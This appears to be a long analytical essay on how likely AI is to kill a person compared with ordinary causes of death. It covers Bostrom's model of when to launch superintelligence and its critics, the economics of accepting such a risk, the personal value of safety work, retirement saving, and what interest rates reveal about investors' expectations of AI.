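Suppose a person's central guess for *d* is 2%, with a 90% chance that the value they would reach with much better information lies between 0.2% and 20%. If the possible values form a bell curve on a log scale, then

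average = midpoint × e^(*σ*²/2)

Here *σ* measures the width of the curve. For a tenfold range on either side of the midpoint, it is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.4. The average is then about 2.7 times the midpoint, or 5.3%. Capping the few values above 100% lowers the average to 5.1%.

Using the average *d* instead of the midpoint can change the ranking. With a ten-year median arrival, AI overtakes all of the parent's ordinary causes of death combined at a *d* of 4.3%. The average is 5.1%, so a person with these beliefs should say that AI is more likely than everything else combined to kill the parent within ten years, even though their midpoint of 2% suggests the opposite.

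*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's well-known essay for a Future Fund contest, combined many people's estimates for each step of the argument and calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. The arithmetic mean of the same results is about 9.7%. Bates argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

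Both figures summarize the same results. Bates got 1.6% from the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability to odds (a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (where n is the number of probabilities) and converts the answer back to a probability. Commenters objected that this does not give the chance that the event happens. For example, if someone is equally likely to live in a world with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe or one with a 50% chance, their overall chance of facing a catastrophe is about 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 3%.

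The geometric mean can legitimately be used to combine several forecasters' estimates of the probability of one event. One commenter noted that it has done better than simple averaging at predicting complex events. It also limits the influence of one very high estimate, but a single estimate of zero makes the result zero.

The right way to combine estimates depends on why they differ. A median or geometric mean may be the better summary if forecasters made careless errors about the same evidence. But if the estimates reflect different ways the world might be, only the ordinary average gives a person's chance of dying. Estimates of AI risk differ for both reasons, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

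Bates was right that a single number leaves out something important. In the example with a midpoint of 2%, there is only about a 29% chance that better information would put *d* above 4.3%. The person should rank AI first today, even though learning more would probably move it down the list.

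## Setting the risk against the deaths AI might prevent

The calculation so far leaves out the deaths AI might prevent. Everyone alive today will die eventually, but AI that outperforms the best medical researchers might cure cancer and heart disease, or even stop ageing. Someone who cares about their own survival should therefore ask whether superhuman AI would lengthen or shorten their life on average.

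The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gave the most detailed answer. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. To Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it, he replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day without it. (Bostrom does not define "superintelligence" or "AGI" precisely, but both are close to superhuman AI.)

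### The break-even rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. A person who faces the same chance of dying, *m*, every year will live 1/*m* more years on average. If each year has quality *q*, the person can expect *q*/*m* quality-adjusted years. Write 0 for life without superintelligence, 1 for life after a successful launch, and *x* for the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people more quality-adjusted years if

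(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

Rearranging gives the highest risk worth taking:

*x* = 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could keep everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which would give people 1,400 more years on average. If quality of life stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise the 33% to 67%.

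The 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Even a small chance of such a long life greatly raises the break-even risk. If a successful launch had a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise added nothing, the average would be 53.6 years and the break-even risk would be 25%. Many people reject longtermism because tiny chances of enormous benefits dominate its calculations, and they could object to this calculation for the same reason.

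Bostrom wrote on his website that it "becomes clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the version he posted on a forum, he wrote "becomes plausible" instead. The weaker wording fits the argument better, since nobody knows how many years superintelligence would add.

### Why the grandparent and the child have different interests

The more years someone has left, the more they stand to lose. Putting the family's remaining years into the rule gives these break-even risks, with the quality of life unchanged:

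| | Years left without AI | AI adds 5 years | AI adds 20 years | AI gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child, 5 | 74.5 | 6% | 21% | 94.7% |
| Parent, 35 | 45.6 | 10% | 30% | 96.7% |
| Grandparent, 70 | 16.0 | 24% | 56% | 98.9% |

The three should accept nearly the same risk if the potential gain is 1,400 years of life, but if the gain is modest, the grandparent should accept nearly three or four times as much risk as the child.

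The rule can also be used in reverse to calculate how many years of life AI must add to make up for a given danger. If superhuman AI arrived today with a *d* of 5%, it would have to add about four years to the child's life, two and a half to the parent's and ten months to the grandparent's. With a *d* of 25%, the figures are about 25, 15 and 5 years. Better treatment for heart disease and cancer might plausibly give the grandparent five more years. For the child, 25 more years would mean an average lifespan of over 100, which probably requires slowing ageing.

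### How long to wait for safer AI

In reality people can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom's next model assumes that each year of research removes a fixed fraction *g* of the remaining risk, while people keep dying of ordinary causes. If the risk today is *p*₀, the wait that gives people the most years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*)

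If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, *r* is 0.105, the expression in square brackets is 1.07, and the best wait is about eight months.

The best wait is short when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 1% of the risk a year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait rises to 9.4 years at 10% a year, but falls to 1.7 years at 90% a year because most of the danger is soon gone.

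Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time:

- He discounts later years by 3% a year, which makes the distant benefits count for less and usually favors waiting longer.
- He assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, which favors launching earlier.
- He gives each extra year of life a little less value than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and this change, which favors waiting, reflects that reluctance.

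The table shows the best wait when research removes 10% of the risk a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Risk if launched today | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
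| With diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The waits are short partly because launching can be the best choice in the model even when it is very dangerous. In the last row, a launch after the best wait still has about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone if the starting risk was 20% or more.

A commenter who rebuilt the model found one misprint. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

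### The cost of waiting a year

A more serious problem is that the model overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years to live. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. The two figures differ because real death rates are low for decades and then rise steeply, while the model keeps them constant.

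Using the UN's projected deaths for people alive today often makes the best wait much longer. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, it increases from eight months to nearly ten years. With a starting risk of 5%, launching at once still gives the most total years of life, but by a small margin.

Using real death rates instead of the average also makes the conflict within the family clearer. Suppose a year of research would lower *d* from 5% to 4.5%, and a successful launch would give everyone a very long life. The chance of dying of something else during that year is 0.015% for the child and 0.17% for the parent. Both should want to wait, since the research removes half a percentage point of risk. The grandparent has a 1.8% chance of dying during the year, so should want the launch now.

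Most people in the world are young enough to be in the parent's position, so a majority would gain from waiting. Launching still yields more life-years in total, because old people would gain a lot from it and each young person would lose only a little. If *d* were 25%, the year's research would lower it by 2.5 percentage points, and even the grandparent should wait.

### Pausing after the capability exists

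Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can study it directly and use it to help with the work. He also expects the gains to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems. These assumptions favor an approach he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that capability quickly and then pausing before wide use.

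In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and research removes 10% of the risk a year until then. Once the capability exists, research removes risk at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, then slows again. If the risk of launching today is 20%, the best pause after the capability exists is about four months. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 50% and three years if it is 80%. If people could build the system immediately instead of waiting five years, the best plan at 20% would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could.

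This plan works only if whoever has the system is willing and able to stop. Bostrom himself notes that leading developers are only a few months ahead of their competitors. A commenter on the forum compared the plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. It is also a guess that the burst of safety progress would happen.

In another of Bostrom's models, developers make progress and also gain information by testing the system repeatedly. They launch sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. Testing improves the expected result in every scenario he tried. In the five-year scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

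The best length for a pause also depends on what else might kill people. Waiting becomes more dangerous if nearly superhuman AI makes war or engineered disease more likely, but much safer if doctors learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long.

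### Priority to the worst off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this view usually favors an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a safer launch later. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he says they still have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries.

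One could instead hold that the child is worse off than the grandparent, who has already had 70 years. On this view, a full life lasts about 70 years and further years add little, so the child has much to lose from an early launch and the grandparent has little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view, though he accepts that it would make the best timeline significantly longer. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people are often ill or lonely, which superintelligence might change. Even now, many old people value their time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

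That study supports the claim that the grandparent's years matter, but it doesn't show whether they matter as much as the child's chance to grow up.

### Higher incomes and longer lives

Jones, whose later work on safety spending is discussed above, had already studied this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). He asks how large a one-time risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. In his model, without AI, incomes grow by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, incomes grow by 10% a year if humanity survives.

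The answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists describe with a number called γ. In the cases below, γ is 2 or 3, which means a fast decline.

| What AI provides | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and death rates fall by half | 29.0% | 26.5% |

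Even infinite income justifies little risk, because money can only improve a year of life so much. The value of a longer life has no such limit, since the added years are as good as the earlier ones. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years, which accounts for most of the 29%. Bostrom's rule would give 50%, because it doesn't discount later years.

Jones also considers γ = 1, where extra income loses its value slowly as people get richer. Faster growth alone then justifies a 35% risk of extinction. He finds γ above 1 more realistic, partly because with γ = 1 or less, any risk short of certainty would be worth taking for infinite income.

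The model counts people who have not been born, so these results do not depend on ignoring future generations. When Jones gave the future more weight, the acceptable risk rose to about 90% if AI also halved death rates, because later generations would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from the model's fixed birth rate, which means that longer lives also lead to a larger population.

Both the economists' and the philosophers' versions of the argument therefore depend on AI improving medicine. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to extend their lives has little reason to accept a *d* above a few percent.

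### What Bostrom's paper leaves out

Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and leaves the question of which timing would be best for humanity's long-term future to later work. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as whether we live in a simulation, whether AI systems have moral status, and how aliens might respond. He thinks these matter but that discussing them would obscure the simpler points.

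He does not endorse any policy, and says that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving AI development to less careful countries or into secret military programs.

Several readers did not think this was enough. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his own views about AI, and said the paper would give him nightmares if policymakers took it up. He argued that scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if there may be no time to publish the rest.

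The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom states his restrictions clearly, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is the "appropriate analogy" for superintelligence. A reader who skipped the section on his assumptions could easily take that for his overall view.

### Killing 97% of people to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concluded that if it is worth taking a 97% chance of killing everyone for 1,400 years of life, it is also worth killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% those years. Almost everyone would find that horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to the original gamble, since the survivors could have children.

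Bostrom replied that he never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple rule shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models include some of the considerations it leaves out. He also thought there may be moral reasons to distinguish between allowing technology to advance and running a lottery in which someone kills people. Some people also care about equal outcomes, and the lottery would leave a few people with very long lives and everyone else dead.

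The commenter answered that the later models face the same objection with smaller numbers. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, for example, the best launch date in the model leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies. One could compare that with killing 32% of people for certain.

Average life expectancy, like expected deaths, is the same whether there is a 10% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that 10% of people die. Jones acknowledges the same limit in his model and notes that many people think the two should count differently. The thought experiment shows that a gain in life expectancy isn't enough to make an action right, but it doesn't show that Bostrom calculated the gain incorrectly.

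### What people want besides more years

Jan Kulveit objected that a count of life-years omits things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and perhaps a world they understand.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children and grandchildren favors waiting, but people also love their parents and grandparents, which favors hurrying, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI might help people understand the world better, and he deferred the wish for humanity's survival to future work. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks each part is worth examining separately.

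Oliver Habryka thought this part wasn't worth examining. He compared it to advice for someone who wants to live and doesn't care how many other people die. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity might already be extinct. Another commenter replied that people who hold person-affecting views are not selfish, since they care about everyone alive, and that many have devoted their lives to helping others.

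Even a little concern for later generations can make the best wait much longer. The commenter who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. For a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, this lengthened the best wait from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live 1,008 more years. With real death rates, a wait of that length is close to the best one for people alive today, so they would give up almost nothing.

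An earlier model, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), shows the same divide. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and found that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even greater risk.

### Whether the extra years would arrive

Every version of the argument assumes that superhuman AI would extend people's lives soon after it arrives. Bostrom expects nearly superhuman AI to have little immediate effect on death rates, because new treatments need long clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. Superhuman AI might face some of the same delays. If its treatments took ten years to reach people, the grandparent would have a 24% chance of dying first.

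The treatments might also reach only some people. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. Average remaining life would then rise by about four hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to roughly 1 in 80,000.

Others objected to treating superintelligence as the only way to live much longer. They suggested that ordinary biotechnology, helped by narrower AI systems, might extend lives without the same danger, or that doctors might preserve people's brains until someone can revive them. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence. He thought current preservation techniques might already be good enough, but that hardly anyone chooses them.

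The critics are right that he gives no probability for a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. His main results assume there won't be one, and he examines the alternative only in separate scenarios. The missing probability matters most for the child, who has 74.5 years left and a reasonable chance of benefiting from decades of ordinary medical progress, while the grandparent probably does not.

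Several commenters also thought he should have considered outcomes worse than death. They argued that if a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, those people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In that case, very long lives would make the result worse.

### Choosing for people who have not agreed

Nobody can opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström thinks that requiring consent from everyone would amount to a ban, which he admits may be too strict. He would at least require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would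 not accept even 1%.

Kulveit had similarly argued that the surgery comparison leaves the decision to a planner instead of the patient. Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice to inform whoever makes it, without deciding who that should be. He expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to try to influence it.

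That answers the charge that he wants to overrule people, but not the objection that some of them would be worse off. Suppose AI would add ten years to everyone's life and *d* is 25%. The grandparent's break-even risk is 38%, the parent's is 18% and the child's is 12%. Launching would raise the grandparent's life expectancy but lower the parent's and the child's, so both would have good reason to refuse. The child is also too young to consent.

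### The harm of delay

Some commenters thought the critics were avoiding the unpleasant fact that delay also kills people. One praised Bostrom for pointing out that a pause could gravely harm billions of living people by holding back medical progress, and added that these people include readers' own parents. On this view, ordinary people's values are closer to Bostrom's assumptions than his critics admit. People are having fewer and fewer children, they argue about politics that affects those now living, and, according to one survey the commenter cited, they do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

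Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He predicted that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people could expect happy lives. Another critic objected that many people who worry about AI are already thinking of their own families, since they expect it to arrive soon.

The harm from delaying AI depends on how many deaths it would prevent. If a successful launch would end ordinary deaths at once, about 62 million people, or 0.75% of those now living, would die in each year of delay. A year's delay would then save lives overall only if it lowered *d* by more than about 0.75 percentage points. That reduction is three-quarters of *d* if *d* is 1%, about a seventh if it is 5%, and about a thirtieth if it is 25%. If AI would prevent a tenth of ordinary deaths in its first year, a year's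 delay that lowered *d* by 0.1 points would be enough to save lives overall.

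## Deciding what to do about a shared risk of death

Almost nobody can delay AI or make it safer on their own. Someone who thinks AI is quite likely to kill them may therefore have very little selfish reason to work against it. Their benefit depends on how much their effort lowers their own risk, and a large risk can be just as hard to change as a small one.

### What one person's effort is worth

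Suppose someone's work lowers everyone's chance of being killed by AI by one in a billion. Across 8.3 billion people, that saves about eight lives on average. The person who does the work gets the same reduction as everyone else, which is worth one cent to them at $10 million a life. The reduction adds at most 1.4 seconds to the 35-year-old parent's life expectancy.

A much more effective effort gives nearly the same answer. If 10,000 people together lowered the risk by one percentage point, each would account for a reduction of one in a million on average. Each person's share would save 8,300 lives in expectation, but would be worth only $10 to that person.

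Nearly all of the benefit of a seat belt, by contrast, goes to the person wearing it. Suppose wearing one halves the parent's risk of dying in a road crash, which lowers their ten-year risk of death by 0.07 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $7,000 to the parent, but it saves less than a thousandth of a life on average. A purely selfish parent should wear the seat belt and leave AI safety to others, even if AI is much more likely than a car crash to kill them.

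One exception is the head of a leading AI company, who might be able to lower the risk by a full percentage point, which would be worth $100,000 to that person. Some private precautions also protect the people who take them. Masks and stored food, for example, might help a family survive an AI-assisted pandemic, though they would be useless if AI killed everyone.

### The reasons that are left

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist conceded that the 2022 post gave people little selfish reason to work on AI safety, and compared the work to fighting climate change. A commenter asked whether this made AI safety a longtermist cause after all, since someone who cared about themselves, their friends and their family, but not about the distant future, wouldn't find it worth working on.

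The commenter is right about friends and family. A parent who values 100 other people's lives as highly as their own should value the one-in-a-billion effort at about a dollar instead of a cent. But billions of strangers are also alive, and someone who values each stranger's life at a ten-thousandth of their own should value the effort at about $8,300. A modest concern for people alive today is enough to make the effort worth thousands of dollars, without counting future generations.

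Many people also believe they have a duty to help others in danger, and the author said the personal argument appealed to this sense of duty. The duty not to endanger others is less controversial, and here too self-interest gives little guidance. If an engineer's work raised everyone's risk of death by one in a billion, it would cause eight expected deaths, but the added risk to the engineer would be valued at only one cent, which almost any salary would outweigh.

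None of this shows that AI safety is the best way to help living people. The same effort might save more than eight lives elsewhere, and the author accepted that one would have to compare how much progress is possible in each area and what it costs.

The selfish case for spending money on AI safety is much stronger for a group than for one person. If 330 million Americans each paid $100 for safety measures that lowered everyone's risk by 1 in 10,000, each would get a benefit worth $1,000. But each person's own $100 would add far less than a cent to that person's benefit, so a selfish person would rather let everyone else pay. That person could still reasonably vote for a tax that made everyone contribute, which is why the cost-benefit arguments about AI are mostly addressed to governments.

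### Saving for retirement

Some decisions do depend on a person's own chance of survival. Money saved for later is useless to someone who dies first, so a risk of death lowers its expected value. The table uses the yearly return, after inflation, on ten-year US government bonds at the start of December, from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). It ignores taxes and ordinary deaths.

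| Chance that AI kills the saver within ten years | Expected value of $1,000 that only keeps up with inflation | Expected value of $1,000 in bonds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,332 |
| 2.5% (middle inputs) | $975 | $1,299 |
| 22.5% (high inputs) | $775 | $1,032 |

Even with the high inputs, the bonds are worth slightly more on average than what the saver put in. A 2.5% chance of death has the same effect as losing about a quarter of a percentage point of interest a year. It is also close to the parent's 2.1% chance of dying of ordinary causes, which few 35-year-olds would consider a reason to stop saving.

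A person who might die before retirement should save less, but only somewhat less unless death is very likely. Suppose the parent would normally divide their money equally between the next 30 years and retirement, and gets the same benefit from each 1% increase in spending whether rich or poor. They should then save *p*/(1 + *p*) of their money, where *p* is the chance that AI doesn't kill them before retirement. This lowers the share they save from 50% to 49% with the middle inputs, and to 43% with the high inputs. If they thought AI had a 90% chance of killing them before retirement, the share would fall to 9%.

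*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in *The Atlantic*, reported that some AI safety researchers don't save for retirement. In October 2026, TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reported that Nate Soares had told *The Atlantic*'s chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, that he had stopped. According to its headline, Soares believes AI "could" wipe out humanity within a decade, whereas *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) attributed his decision to certainty. The difference matters because stopping makes sense for someone who is nearly sure of extinction, but someone who thinks it is only possible should keep saving. These reports show that a few prominent people act on their beliefs, but not how common this is.

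Extinction would also remove one reason to save, which is to leave money to heirs. If a parent dies of cancer at 50, their child can inherit the savings and collect life insurance, but if AI kills everyone, no one is left to receive either.

What happens to survivors could affect the value of savings far more than the risk of death does. If AI makes everyone rich, an extra $1,000 will hardly matter. If it takes the parent's job and nobody shares the gains, savings might be all the parent has. Suppose these two futures are equally likely, and $1,000 is worth a tenth of its usual value to the parent in the first and three times its usual value in the second. On average, it is worth 55% more than usual, which more than offsets even a 25% chance of dying before spending it.

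Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) explores another reason to save. If people's wealth when AI arrives determines how much AI labor they control afterwards, they have an incentive to save beforehand. Someone who expects AI soon but thinks it probably won't kill them could therefore reasonably save more than other people.

### Having children

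The risk changes a newborn's prospects less than one might expect. If survivors live no longer than people do now, an American newborn's life expectancy falls from 79 years to about 76 under the middle inputs and to about 60 under the high inputs. In 1900, life expectancy was below 60 almost everywhere, and hardly anyone thinks people were wrong to have children then.

Many parents worry that the child might die at six, a possibility the average doesn't show. But most people would consider a short, happy life worth living, and deciding against having a child doesn't save anyone from the catastrophe. A couple who want children may also have less reason to wait, since much of the value of raising a child comes in the early years. The decision is harder for someone who is nearly certain that everyone will die within a few years, and depends on whether they think having a child in that situation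 is fair to the child.

### What interest rates can show

If many people expected to die soon, they would presumably save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to look for signs that investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to become rich soon also have little reason to save, so rates should rise whether investors expect AI to kill everyone or to make everyone wealthy. The standard formula is

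*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and *g* is the economy's growth rate. *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, including their yearly chance of dying, and *σ* is how strongly they prefer steady spending. If *ρ* is 1% and *σ* is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues combined Ajeya Cotra's revised timeline for transformative AI with a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that it raises economic growth to 30% a year. Their model gave a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years would have raised the rate by 6.5 percentage points. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly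 wrong.

Chow and colleagues have fairly good evidence that growth affects interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth. For the risk of death, they relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Some studies also found that people who feared nuclear war saved less during the Cold War, but Chow and colleagues thought those studies had severe limitations. They found essentially no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates.

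In theory, real interest rates are linked more dependably to the risk of death than to economic growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) found that a higher risk of death raises real rates in every type of model they considered. Faster growth might not raise them if it is very uncertain, if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbors, or if new products keep extra money valuable.

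But interest rates are very weak evidence about *d*. Raising the chance that AI kills everyone from 0% to 100% in Chow and colleagues' model raised the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because expected wealth and expected death have nearly the same effect. If investors accepted the middle inputs and expected no extra growth, the ten-year rate would rise by only about 0.25 percentage points, which would be hard to notice. According to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026), the 30-year rate, not adjusted for inflation, fell by 0.185 points in six trading days in November. Low interest rates are therefore evidence against imminent explosive economic growth, but are compatible with a 2.5% chance of being killed by AI within ten years.

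### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Markets are usually good at forecasting because people can make money by correcting mistakes. That incentive is weak here, since an investor who bets on AI arriving soon may end up dead or too rich to care about the winnings. A commenter on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to Chow and colleagues' *AGI and the EMH*, pointed out that nobody pays financial analysts to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the main post doubted that traders had any probability for transformative AI in mind.

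In response to the first point, Chow and colleagues argued that an investor can profit if other people come to expect AI before it arrives, and can spend borrowed money right away whether or not they do. Borrowing works for people with extreme views. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within a year should expect to repay only $5 of an interest-free $10 loan. For a person who accepts the middle inputs, the advantage is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is usually less than the margin a bank charges above the government's rate. The second objection is harder to answer, at least for 2023.

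Other economists dispute that AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a later paper by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe investments falls to near zero. This can happen if the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets and everyone else becomes more eager to hold safe ones.

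The bond market's reaction to new AI models also complicates the argument. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term US government bond yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner.

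In the simplest model, a fall like this means that investors expect slower growth or think that extinction and unlimited wealth have become less likely. Faster AI progress would be a strange reason to believe either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including Maresca's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* presents another, that AI could improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds the puzzle that yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Investors seem to pay attention to AI, but the direction rates move doesn't show what they expect.

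Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues wrote. In March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He still thought it was within the normal historical range and far below what it would be if investors shared the expectations of people in San Francisco. By late September, the rate was about 2.95% (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026).

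That is about 1.35 points higher than at the end of 2022. Investors starting to take AI seriously may be one cause, since a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 1.1 points in Chow and colleagues' model. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that rates also jumped after the American tariff announcement of April 2025 and after the start of the war between the United States and Iran. Wolfers's *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market* (2026) discusses another cause, heavy borrowing by the government and for building AI. Halperin also thought AI companies' borrowing was probably raising rates already. Companies borrow to build data centers because they expect to make money from AI, so a rise caused by their borrowing isn't evidence that lenders expect AI to kill them.

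### Whether thinking about it does harm

Several readers of the 2022 post disliked being told that they might die. One worried about the mental health of young people in effective altruism and feared that, over the next decade, some of them were more likely to die from suicide or risky activities than from an existential catastrophe. This reader suspected a link between poor mental health and a focus on dying in such a catastrophe, but called this an intuition.

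The post's author shared the concern, said it was the biggest reason they had hesitated to publish, and was open to the argument that the post had done more harm than good. One reply pointed out that a 3.7% risk isn't very high and that dying young is unlikely. But another reader had never realized that the ordinary risk of dying within 30 years was about 5%, and found that frightening too.

With the middle inputs, AI is 13 times as likely as suicide to kill the average 35-year-old American within ten years. But a severely depressed person may have a much higher risk of suicide than average, so the comparison with suicide is plausible for some people. Nobody in the discussion had data on whether reading about AI risk makes people depressed, or whether already anxious people are more drawn to the subject.

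Readers also disagreed about its effect on judgment. One thought that fear of death would make people less playful and imaginative, and lead them to choose worse projects and careers. This reader suggested that a general obsessed with dying will probably make more mistakes. The author had the opposite intuition, that people neglect AI safety because it seems strange and abstract, and that a personal example helps correct this. Another reader said the post had made them feel for the first time that AI could kill them, not just "humanity".

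Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on the person. Someone who already works on AI safety has less to gain from being frightened than someone who has never taken the risk seriously. A person who fears a car crash can put on a seat belt, but there is no such easy precaution against AI, so once someone has decided how to vote, what to give and whether to work on the problem, further worry does little to make them safer. One commenter wondered whether researchers who study cancer, heart disease or ageing find it motivating or depressing that their own failures might contribute to their deaths, but nobody on the thread knew.
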